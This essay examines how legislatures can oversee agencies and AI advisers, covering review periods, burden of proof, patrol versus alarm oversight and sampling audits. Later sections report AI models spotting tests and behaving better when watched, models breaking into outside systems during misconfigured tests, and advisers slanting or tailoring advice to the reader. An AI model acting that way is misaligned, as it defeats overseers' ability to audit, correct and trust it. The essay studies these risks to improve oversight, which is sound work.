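A waiting period is less useful when AI can write analysis faster than people can read it. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* describes a DOGE proposal to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The proposal allotted 12 minutes of human review to each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds to each public comment. At that rate, an official would get through the 700,000 comments on the particle limit in less than two hours. It is unclear whether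 agencies followed the plan, but Ascher and Lewis report that senior Department of Transportation officials also hoped to draft rules with AI in minutes or even seconds.

Suppose a committee has four staff members who can each carefully read 60 technical pages a day. In a 30-day waiting period with 21 working days, they can read about 5,000 pages. An AI adviser could produce that much in an afternoon and replace it with a revised version the next morning. The waiting period would then end without anyone having read the final analysis. To prevent this, the committee could limit the length of the analysis that counts as support for a recommendation and restart the waiting period after any substantial revision.

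Slow procedures also limit how many changes an agency proposes. An agency that needs three years to change one number has to choose its projects carefully, while an AI adviser can have 200 recommendations pending at once. If each could take effect after 30 days without objection, most would take effect unread. The reversion point, meaning what happens if the committee does nothing, therefore matters more than the length of the wait. A recommendation should lapse at the end of the period unless members have voted for it. The committee may also need to cap the number pending, though both rules would block some good advice.

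Affected groups still need time to organise, because people do not form coalitions any faster than before. But the comments they send are becoming harder to interpret. Caputo notes that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings. AI also makes even a detailed technical comment easy to produce, so legislators learn less from receiving one. Caputo suggests verifying that a real person is behind each comment, which would make public support harder to fake but would not show how strongly that person objects.

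### Who has to show that a recommendation is sound

American courts describe an agency that uses a mathematical model to support a rule as having an "affirmative burden" to explain the model's assumptions and methods, and to provide a full analytical defence of any part that someone challenges. Ascher and Lewis argue that the same duty covers a language model. The agency would have to explain how it chose the system, what it asked, how it validated the answers and why it considers them reliable.

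Caputo's deference to audit changes who carries this burden. The agency must show that it evaluated the system properly, and a challenger must then find a specific flaw. For routine work, this avoids arguing about the same system in thousands of separate cases. It is riskier for unusual questions, because a system that passed its audit on ordinary cases may be wrong about a case unlike any in the tests. The challenger may also be a small organisation with little chance of discovering why the system was wrong.

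A committee can set the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. If a sound recommendation would bring a benefit of 1 and an unsound one would cause a loss of 4, the committee should act only if it thinks the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be sound. If the benefit and loss are equal, the threshold falls to 50%. The committee should require less proof for a pilot programme it can end next month than for a rule that a president could keep in place by vetoing its repeal.

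A very capable adviser that can write a convincing case for anything can satisfy any burden of proof that consists of written argument. Supporters of its recommendation should therefore have to produce evidence that the system did not write, such as a record of correct forecasts on similar questions or a calculation that independent staff have repeated. The developer should supply the information about the system, because outsiders cannot obtain it. Caputo would let courts order disclosure under conditions that protect trade secrets, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

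Human sign-off is a poor substitute for such evidence because people tend to defer to algorithmic recommendations even when their job is to check them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Caputo's remedies include auditing how quickly officials approve recommendations and requiring them to write their own justification in the most important cases, though an official could ask an AI system to write it.

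### When checks become a map

All these duties work better if they are clear and stable, but *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that clear and stable checks can also help a later government abuse the system. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass review and actions that reviewers flag the "alignment surface". Here "alignment" means compliance with law and procedure, not sharing human values. Officials with access can probe this boundary by submitting a draft, seeing whether it passes, and revising it until a harmful version gets through.

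In Peterson's model, one government sets up AI-assisted procedures and a successor, which may be autocratic, inherits them. An autocrat can break the rules openly or look for damaging actions that the rules allow. Suppose each attempt to find such an action has a 1% chance of passing review, doing harm and lasting long enough to matter. With five attempts at each of ten decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. With twenty attempts at each, it is about 87%. Standardised checks increase the chance of success per attempt, because officials can reuse what they learn from one rejection in later attempts and in other offices.

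In the simplified version, exposure to this kind of abuse is *μ*₀ + *ηxs*. Here *x* is the scale on which the government uses AI-assisted review, *s* is how standardised the review is, *μ*₀ is the exposure that would exist anyway, and *η* measures how easily insiders can exploit the process. The probability of successful abuse is 1 − e<sup>−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*)</sup>. It reaches any chosen danger level *p* when the scale reaches

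*x* = (−ln(1 − *p*) − *μ*₀) / (*ηs*).

For example, let *x* be the share of official decisions that go through the system, with *μ*₀ = 0.05 and *η* = 1. A country that tolerates at most a 20% chance of abuse reaches that limit at 35% of decisions when *s* is 0.5, but at only 19% when *s* is 0.9.

Standardisation also makes open violations easier to detect, so at first it usually reduces the total risk. It begins to increase the risk when (1 − *F*₀)*ηx* exceeds the rate at which further standardisation reduces *F*₀, the probability that open abuse succeeds. With *F*₀ at 0.2, *x* at 0.5 and *η* at 1, raising *s* by 0.1 has to cut *F*₀ by more than about 4 percentage points to reduce the total risk. Early reforms may well achieve this. Later ones often add paperwork faster than enforcement, while making the system easier for insiders to learn.

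McCubbins and colleagues expected procedures to protect a law from later politicians. Peterson argues that those politicians can also use the procedures to learn what they can get away with. However, Peterson's model contains no data, and nobody has measured its main quantities. Peterson also acknowledges that the result can disappear if clearer rules shrink the grey area between legal and illegal actions quickly enough, and expects the mechanism to be weaker where AI only advises. A committee still has to vote on a recommendation, so opponents have a chance to object. The danger grows if members start to treat passing the AI review as sufficient reason to vote yes.

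In Peterson's model, the standardisation that helps insiders predict what will pass increases risk, while auditability, which helps outsiders see what happened, reduces it. Peterson therefore does not recommend keeping worse records. Governments can partly separate auditability from standardisation by limiting how many drafts an official may test, keeping the people who run the checks apart from those who act on the results, and making harmful decisions quicker to reverse. These safeguards take time to build, and a government under pressure to cut costs may expand its use of AI first. Later governments may then find the system too expensive to dismantle fully.

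Caputo's devices would need similar protection. The material-change trigger works best if the agency defines the threshold in advance, but a vendor that knows the threshold could divide one large change into ten small updates, none of which requires notice. A committee could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one it approved, rather than with the previous version.

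## Police patrols and fire alarms in legislative oversight

A procedure restrains an agency only if somebody notices when the agency breaks it, or follows it but still departs from what the legislature wanted. Legislators can look for these problems themselves or rely on others to report them. People overseeing AI systems face the same choice between audits and incident reports, but most of the evidence on how well either method works comes from the US Congress.

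### Two ways of finding violations

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two forms of legislative oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, hoping to find violations of their goals and discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to detect violations and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. These means include notice and comment and the right to sue. The paper argues that political scientists who accused Congress of neglecting oversight, because its committees seldom examined agencies' work systematically, had noticed only the police-patrol form.

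Suppose an agency issues 1,000 pollution permits a year and ten of them break the law. A committee whose staff can study 20 permits has about an 18% chance of finding any of the ten, and the staff will spend most of their time on permits that harm nobody. People who live beside the ten plants may already know about the smoke. If they can complain easily, the committee can study only the permits they complain about, leaving most of the detection to the neighbours.

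McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want credit from potential supporters. Patrols take up legislators' time with violations that no supporter cares about and miss others that supporters do care about, while an alarm comes from a complainant who will be grateful for help. Alarms also suit vague laws. If Congress has told an agency to act "in the public interest", its members may not know whether they object to a decision until somebody affected by it explains what it did. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) notes, in summarizing the argument, that an agency that expects complaints may not depart from the law at all. A legislature that rarely patrols may therefore still have considerable control.

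Congressional committees also spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, as MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that in recent Congresses House committees held a median of 221 critical hearings a year and Senate committees held 82. Some of these hearings were responses to alarms, since a committee that receives a serious complaint often holds a hearing about it. An alarm achieves little unless a legislator decides to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that researchers know much less about these individual decisions to intervene than about the procedures that prompt them.

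### When a complaint is worth believing

People who complain about an agency usually want something from it, and they may exaggerate or lie. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) sets out the conditions under which a legislature can still learn from them. In its model, a committee has to choose between the existing policy and an agency's proposal, whose effects the committee doesn't understand. A group that does understand the proposal tells the committee that it is better or worse than the existing policy. The committee can then spend resources investigating for itself or decide based on what it has heard.

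As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the committee can believe a group that shares its aims but learns nothing from one with opposite aims. When their aims partly overlap, a penalty for lying helps, but it does not make every statement true. Suppose the existing particle limit is 9 micrograms and the committee wants a stricter one. The agency proposes a complicated new rule, and only the group knows what limit it amounts to. If the committee exposes a lie, the group loses as much as it would from a limit 4 micrograms further from its ideal. The chance of exposure is one in four, so the expected penalty equals the loss from a limit 1 microgram further away.

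The group will not lie to influence a change of less than 1 microgram, because it could not gain enough to outweigh the penalty. If the group calls the proposal worse, the committee can therefore rule out a small improvement, to a limit between 8 and 9, but not a large improvement that the group badly wants to stop. A modest penalty does not deter the lies that would benefit the group most.

The committee can also learn from costly actions, such as a group paying for a lawsuit. If preparing the proposal cost the agency as much as it would gain from changing the limit by 1.5 micrograms, the committee can infer that the proposed change is larger than that, but not whether it is good.

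The remaining condition is that somebody might check the message. Rivals often do this. A trade association that misleads a committee about a rule's cost risks a rebuttal from an environmental group, and may lose access to members who have little time for lobbyists. Congress can also ask its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check. Lupia and McCubbins found that, apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all of them are absent, the committee learns nothing from alarms. If inspection is also too expensive, delegating a decision means giving up control over it.

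In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the model, Bawn (1994) argued that it should assume more extreme complainants. Regulation has winners and losers, and both usually hold more extreme positions than Congress or the agency, because Congress and the agency have to balance the two. A committee will therefore seldom find a complainant that shares its views, but it does know which way each group leans. In Bawn's example, Congress is more likely to be sure what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants from air quality rules than what the current rules achieve. Such a committee has more reason to rely on rivalry and penalties than on finding an honest ally.

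### How far a complaint should change a legislator's mind

The value of an alarm depends on how often it sounds when nothing is wrong, as well as how often it catches a violation. Suppose a legislator believes that 100 of an agency's 1,000 decisions violate the law's purpose. A careful group complains about 80 of those 100 and about 90 of the 900 proper decisions. Of its 170 complaints, 80 are justified, so a complaint raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 47%. Silence lowers it to about 2%, since 20 of the 830 decisions that draw no complaint are violations.

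| Complainant | Share of violations it reports | Share of proper decisions it complains about | Chance of a violation after a complaint | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful group | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Alarmist group | 80% | 40% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Poorly organised group | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9.0% |

The alarmist group catches as many violations as the careful one, but its complaints are much less useful. If an investigation costs 1 and stopping a violation is worth 4, the legislator should investigate only when the probability of a violation is above 25%. The legislator then investigates every complaint from the careful group and none from the alarmist group, even though 80 of the alarmist group's complaints are justified.

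Cameron and Gordon describe the same "boy who cried wolf" problem in the courts, citing a model by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec. A dissenting judge on an appeals court can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If the dissenter has extreme views and objects to every minor departure, the Supreme Court may stop paying attention to the dissents.

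Several weak alarms can together provide useful evidence if they are independent. When one alarmist group complains about a decision, the probability of a violation is 18%. If a second such group judges the decision independently and also complains, the probability rises to 31%, which is enough to justify an investigation. If the second group copied the first one's letter, the probability stays at 18%. A legislator who counts complaints without checking where they came from could easily confuse the two cases.

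### Alarms that ring on one side only

Real complainants tend to report only the mistakes that harm them, whereas the example so far treats violations the same regardless of whom they hurt. Cameron and Gordon use an example from the economist Canice Prendergast, in which students protest when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but keep quiet about an unexpectedly high one. People who apply to an agency for a benefit behave the same way.

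In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (1996), Hugo Hopenhayn and Susanne Lohmann studied political oversight that depends on outside signals. Bias in such signals matters because officials can anticipate who will complain. For example, suppose an official must choose a strict or a lax rule for a factory. If the strict rule is a mistake, the owner complains 80% of the time. If the lax rule is a mistake, the people downwind complain 10% of the time, because most never learn what made them ill. An official who only wanted to avoid complaints would need to be at least 89% sure the strict rule was right before choosing it.

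The legislature might see very few complaints, all of them honest, and conclude that the agency was doing well. Discounting the owners' complaints would help a little, but the legislature would still know nothing about most of the lax mistakes. It would have to look for those itself or pay someone else to. If inspectors raised the chance of detecting a lax mistake to 80%, the official would again choose whichever rule was more likely to be right.

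### What a quiet committee can mean

A committee that holds one hearing a year on an agency may be supervising it closely or hardly at all. The agency might commit one violation a year, which the committee always investigates, or 50, of which the committee investigates one. Both cases produce one hearing a year, so an observer cannot distinguish them by counting hearings. Researchers call such explanations observationally equivalent.

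*The Myth of the Runaway Bureaucracy*, an essay on the Cato Institute's website, applies this argument to congressional oversight. Hearings take time and resources, and an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Infrequent and superficial hearings are therefore what one would expect if Congress had firm control, although scholars had used them as evidence that agencies were independent. Researchers have to look at what an agency does to tell which explanation is correct.

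Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, tested this idea on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC became much more aggressive during the 1970s, proposing, among other things, to restrict television advertising to children. In 1979 and 1980 Congress held critical hearings, briefly let the agency's funding lapse and passed a law limiting its powers. Many observers thought Congress had finally regained control of the agency.

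Weingast and Moran argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been doing what its overseers in the Senate wanted. Senators who favoured an active FTC left the responsible subcommittee in the late 1970s, and their successors wanted the agency to do less. If the FTC had been independent, its choice of cases should not have followed the subcommittee's views. Weingast and Moran measured those views by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gave to senators, and found that the agency's mix of cases changed with the ratings.

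In *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), the political scientist Terry Moe replied that the theory offered "little more than an assertion" about how rewards and sanctions make an agency comply. A subcommittee can threaten to write a punitive bill, but the full committee, both chambers and usually the president must agree to it, and the final version may look nothing like what the subcommittee threatened. Moe also objected that the theory left out the agency's motives and resources.

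The FTC's history gives some support to this objection. President Richard Nixon's appointees began to reform the agency in 1970, after reports by the American Bar Association and associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had criticised it for doing too little. The consumer movement, then popular, could have influenced senators and the FTC separately. Weingast and Moran's correlation is better evidence of control than a count of hearings, but it does not show that the subcommittee caused the agency's choices.

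Feinstein uses Moe's point about threats to suggest another reason a committee might not hold hearings. If an agency ignores a hearing, the committee needs Congress to pass a law. A committee whose views differ from those of the whole chamber may worry that a hearing will draw attention to the subject and lead to a law it likes even less than the agency's conduct, so it may ignore conduct it dislikes. Feinstein found that hearings were more common when the subcommittee's chair and the chamber's majority had similar views. A committee that holds no hearings may therefore be satisfied with the agency, negligent, or worried about what the rest of the chamber would do.

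### Do hearings change what agencies do?

For decades researchers studied when Congress holds hearings but said little about what hearings achieve, partly because it is hard to know what an agency would have done without them. Feinstein illustrates the difficulty with a law that Congress passed in 2000, after defective Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. The law required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set up a system for detecting vehicle defects by mid-2002. In January 2002 an inspector general, an official who audits a department from within, criticised the agency's slow progress. Members of a House subcommittee repeated the criticism at a hearing the next month, and the agency finished the first part of the system later that year.

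The hearing looks less effective when one considers the other problems in the inspector general's report. Members also complained that a rule on tyre-pressure warnings was late, but a court struck down the agency's first version and the work was still unfinished in September 2004. The agency did act on a recommendation that its analysts review one another's decisions about recalls, although no member had raised this at a hearing. Some problems are easier to fix than others, so comparing all the problems that received hearings with all those that didn't would be misleading.

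Feinstein therefore compared similar problems. The data cover 14,431 "infractions," or criticisms of agencies, that appeared from 1991 to 2012 in inspector general reports, GAO lists of management challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. An algorithm matched each infraction that led to a hearing within a year with one that did not. The two had to concern the same subject, come from the same two-year Congress, and be similar in press attention, the type of agency, and the political views of the agency and its overseers.

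Of the infractions that received a hearing, 33.3% came up again the following year, compared with 40.9% of those that did not, a reduction of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5%. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent about 47 repeated infractions a year. The effect was similar whether or not the same party controlled the House and the presidency. For the most politically contentious subjects, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but this could be due to chance.

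Matching accounts only for differences that a researcher can measure. Committees may prefer problems that an agency is already close to solving, or that matter to an influential donor, and Feinstein had no data on donors' interests. The measure of recurrence is also rough. It records whether anyone criticised the same agency again in the same one of 42 subject categories, so a second, unrelated purchasing scandal could count as a recurrence. If auditors stopped writing about an unsolved problem, it would count as solved. But the comparison also leaves out anything an agency does to avoid a hearing, so it may understate the overall effect of oversight.

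Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, a problem they could measure in dollars. These are payments that an agency should not have made, or that it made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefits paid to a fraudster or Medicare payments for unnecessary treatment. Federal agencies made $247 billion of them in fiscal year 2022. Both parties and successive presidents have wanted to reduce improper payments, so Ban and Hill did not have to decide whose goals the agencies should have followed.

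The study used data from 2000 to 2021 to compare agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with agencies whose officials had not. It allowed for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected every agency in a given year. In each year after a hearing, the share of an agency's payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points. For individual programmes, the annual fall was about 0.17 points. Programmes' estimated rates rose in the year of the hearing, probably because officials looked harder for mistakes.

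In 2021, for example, about $697 million of the $49 billion paid out by a highway construction programme was improper. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in that rate would have cut improper payments by $99 million, to roughly $598 million. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average improper payment rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five laws. Ban and Hill conclude that oversight has only a limited effect.

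Even this small effect is uncertain. When Ban and Hill estimated a single change after a hearing instead of a steady decline, the rate averaged 1.5 points lower in later years, a large improvement. Another method, designed to avoid comparing agencies with others that had already had hearings, gave very imprecise results and no sign of a substantial effect. Earlier changes in payment rates did not predict which agencies had to testify, so it is unlikely that committees were just choosing agencies whose rates were already moving.

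Some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from their units. A fall of 0.17 percentage points from an average rate of 5.9% is a relative reduction of about 3% in one year. If the decline continued at that pace for six years, it would total about 17%, close to Feinstein's figure. It is unclear whether the decline does continue, because agencies may lose interest once the committee has moved on.

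The type of problem probably matters too. An agency head can often correct a specific lapse, such as a missed deadline, by giving it priority. Payment errors depend on old computer systems, missing documents and the conduct of contractors and claimants, and harsh questioning at a hearing does little to fix these. An agency can also avoid another mention in Feinstein's data by fixing the problem an auditor criticised, while Ban and Hill's measure improves only if errors become less common overall.

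Feinstein estimated that hearings had no larger an effect on politically contentious subjects than on others, which gives little support to the idea that agencies take payment errors less seriously because voters find them dull. Together, the studies suggest that a committee should expect more from a hearing about a particular failure than from one where it tells an agency to perform better in general.

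### People who never raise the alarm

Fire alarms would also mostly miss improper payments. People who are overpaid have no reason to report it, and each taxpayer loses too little to investigate. Of the 34,419 contacts between legislators and 11 agencies that Ban and Hill examined, only 80 were about payment issues. Agencies discover these errors by auditing samples of their own payments, as in a police patrol. Most of the infractions Feinstein studied have a similar origin, with 11,970 of the 14,431 coming from inspectors general.

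An agency can cause serious harm without drawing complaints. The people harmed may not know that the agency caused it, or each may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, even though their combined losses are large. *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, which applies principal-agent theory to financial regulation, describes legislators as judging agencies by a "decibel meter" of constituents' complaints. The volume of complaints depends on people's ability to complain as well as on how badly an agency has treated them.

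The poorly organised group in the earlier table reports only a fifth of the violations that affect it. Its silence lowers the probability of a violation only from 10% to 9%, while silence from the careful group lowers it to 2.4%. A legislator who treats silence from either group as good news will badly underestimate violations against the people least able to complain.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought this bias was smaller than critics feared, because disadvantaged groups often have spokesmen and individuals can take their problems to their own representative's office. Congress can also make it easier to complain by funding participation or widening the right to sue, but as Bawn notes, it chooses who gets this help. A group that lacked influence when the law passed may therefore find it hard to raise an alarm later, and legislators who are content with that have no reason to patrol on its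 behalf.

### When several overseers leave the work to each other

An agency usually answers to several committees in each chamber. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows that these committees can provide too little oversight even when they all want the same thing from the agency. In the model, each committee decides separately whether to put resources into an audit. Because all the committees learn what any one of them finds, each has an incentive to leave the auditing to another.

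Suppose an audit has a 60% chance of uncovering a problem, and knowing about the problem is worth 10 to each of two committees. The audit is worth 6 to each committee, so if it costs 7, neither will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 12 to them together. A single committee that received all the benefits would pay for it.

Better tools do not necessarily solve this. If an audit costs only 2.2, both committees will conduct one, because a second audit still adds 2.4 to the expected benefit of the committee that conducts it. Together they have an 84% chance of finding the problem. If a new method raises each audit's chance of success to 70%, the second audit adds only 2.1, so one committee drops out and the chance of finding the problem falls to 70%. After costs, the committees' combined gain falls from 12.4 to 11.8. In Gailmard's model, a more effective form of oversight can therefore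 leave the overseers worse off.

Publicity can offset this, because a committee that exposes waste does not share the headlines with the others. In the first example, a committee that expected publicity worth more than 1 would pay for the audit alone. Publicity helps most with scandals that reporters want to cover, and less with a technical fault in how an agency estimates deaths from fine particles.

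Feinstein recommends giving several committees responsibility for each agency, so that if one fails to act because it disagrees with the chamber, another can. This makes sense when the committees have different views. When their views are similar, Gailmard's model suggests that adding another committee may only give each one more reason to wait for the others, unless the legislature also decides which one must do the oversight.

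## Audits and complaints as checks on AI advisers

Police-patrol oversight, in which a committee routinely audits decisions, should be much easier with an AI adviser than with officials. A committee can put the same question to an AI adviser a thousand times, then change one fact and ask again. Copies of the system that have no record of the earlier conversations will answer as if for the first time. The committee can't find out in the same way what the EPA would have decided in 2024 if one of its studies had come out differently, because the agency decided once and its staff remember doing so. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, may be harder to build for AI advisers, because people harmed by bad advice often won't know that an AI system gave it.

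### How to patrol an AI adviser

An audit starts with a random sample of the advice the system has already given. For each recommendation, the committee's staff need the question, the documents that came with it, the full answer and the version of the system. The sample should be random because staff who choose the cases themselves will tend to pick controversial ones and may miss slanted answers that look routine.

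The staff then rerun each question with one fact changed. Suppose a brief on the particle limit names the power company that would pay most for a stricter limit. The staff would replace only that name with an invented one. If the recommendation changes, the name probably influenced it and should not have. They can also change a fact that ought to matter, such as the number of deaths a stricter limit would prevent, to see whether the advice changes. Arcuschin and colleagues used similar pairs of prompts to find the bias in models' loan decisions, which the models' stated reasons did not mention.

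An AI system's answers vary from one run to the next, so one pair of answers proves little. If the adviser recommends the laxer limit in 50% of runs with one name and 60% with the other, the staff need about 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The staff can easily run an AI system 800 times, but an official asked to make the same decision that often would remember the earlier answers.

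The staff can also compare copies of the adviser by telling one that the question comes from a member who favours strict rules, and another that it comes from a member close to the power industry. If the first recommends 8 and the second 10, the adviser is fitting its advice to the reader. Agreement between copies is less informative, because they share their training and tend to repeat the same mistakes. A system from another developer is a better comparison, but it isn't fully independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

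Finally, experts grade the sampled advice, preferably without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The committee also has to test its graders, which its staff can do by mixing in some recommendations they have deliberately slanted and counting how many the graders catch.

### How many recommendations to check

Suppose that 1 recommendation in 1,000 is slanted. The chance that a random sample of *n* recommendations includes at least one that is slanted is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3,000. If an expert needs two hours to check each recommendation, checking all 3,000 will take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

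The expert grading the sample must also recognise a slanted recommendation. If graders catch only half of the slanted recommendations they read, the committee needs a sample of about 6,000 for the same 95% chance of catching one. If they catch one in ten, it needs about 30,000. Graders also object to some sound advice. If they object to 1% of it, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 mistaken objections and at most a handful of justified ones, and someone will have to tell them apart.

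If perfect graders find nothing wrong in 3,000 recommendations, the committee can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are slanted. An adviser that makes 100,000 recommendations a year could still be slanting almost 100 of them, and those might be the most important ones.

A committee that knows where to look needs far fewer checks. Suppose that all the slanted recommendations concern power companies, which make up 2% of cases, and that one in 20 of those cases is slanted. A random sample of 59 of them then has a 95% chance of including a slanted one. But a committee that guesses the wrong subject will find nothing, so it should also check some cases at random from the full set.

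### Advisers that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the adviser behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and gives sound advice on those, the rate of slanted answers in tests falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the staff need ten times as many test questions.

Developers' own audits suggest that this problem is growing. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity during automated tests to estimate how often a model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32% of test transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An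 auditor therefore can't correct for it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An AI adviser that mistook a committee's real question for an exercise might be similarly careless.

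Sampling past advice avoids much of the risk that the system will recognize a test, because it gave the advice before anyone selected it for inspection. Reruns carry more of that risk, since a question that lacks the usual follow-up or mentions an invented company may look like a test. Staff can make reruns more realistic by sending them through the same accounts and in the same format as ordinary requests, and by borrowing details from real cases.

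### Errors the auditor cannot see

Auditing past records works only if the auditor can tell from them what happened, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They point out that human reviewers often miss mistakes because they don't understand the system well enough to recognise certain kinds of failure.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how a large patrol can miss a violation, even one that is easy to define. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that belonged in the search, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found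 the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A slanted recommendation may not leave traces that a computer can search for, as a break-in does. An adviser's memo can give slightly too much weight to the cost of filters and slightly too little to asthma even if every sentence in it is true. An expert who shares the adviser's assumptions will give the memo a good grade.

### Asking a person to approve everything

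Many governments have tried to avoid the sampling problem by requiring a person to review every decision that involves an algorithm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. They included European limits on decisions based solely on automated processing, a Canadian rule that humans must make the final decision in high-risk cases, and a Washington State law requiring "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.

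Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse. An agency may adopt a flawed system because a human reviewer makes it seem safe, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Later research largely supports this conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the system at the task, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. The experiments used older systems, but the pattern should concern legislatures because human review seems to add least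 where the adviser is most capable. However, the studies mostly measured accuracy, and a reviewer may still be useful for making value judgements or giving citizens someone to appeal to.

Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, instead of relying on the reviewer. The justification would have to include evidence that any planned human review works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. A legislature could apply the same rule to its own AI advisers. If its staff caught only 5 of 50 deliberately slanted recommendations in a trial, the legislature would know before adopting the system that staff approval offered little protection against slanted advice.

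### What an outside patrol could establish

Few legislatures could themselves carry out such tests on the most capable systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now does some of this work. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developer did not intend. METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026).

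They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that a higher risk would have become known. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

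Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they examined the company's argument rather than its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The review is useful evidence of how strong Anthropic's case was, but a legislature should not treat it as lasting proof of safety, because an argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities has to be made again for each more capable model. The review also concerned catastrophic harm, so an adviser could pass it and still be biased towards power companies.

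Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the firm they examine or depend on it financially. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, to avoid helping other developers.

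A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. METR's own access had depended on Anthropic's agreement. The American Congress is in a stronger position with its own agencies, because its auditor, the GAO, has a legal right to their records.

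### Who can raise an alarm

Users can complain to the developer, often by pressing a button that marks an answer as bad, or go to the press. California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws requiring companies to report some incidents involving the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose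 evidence that officials can check. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a report.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches.

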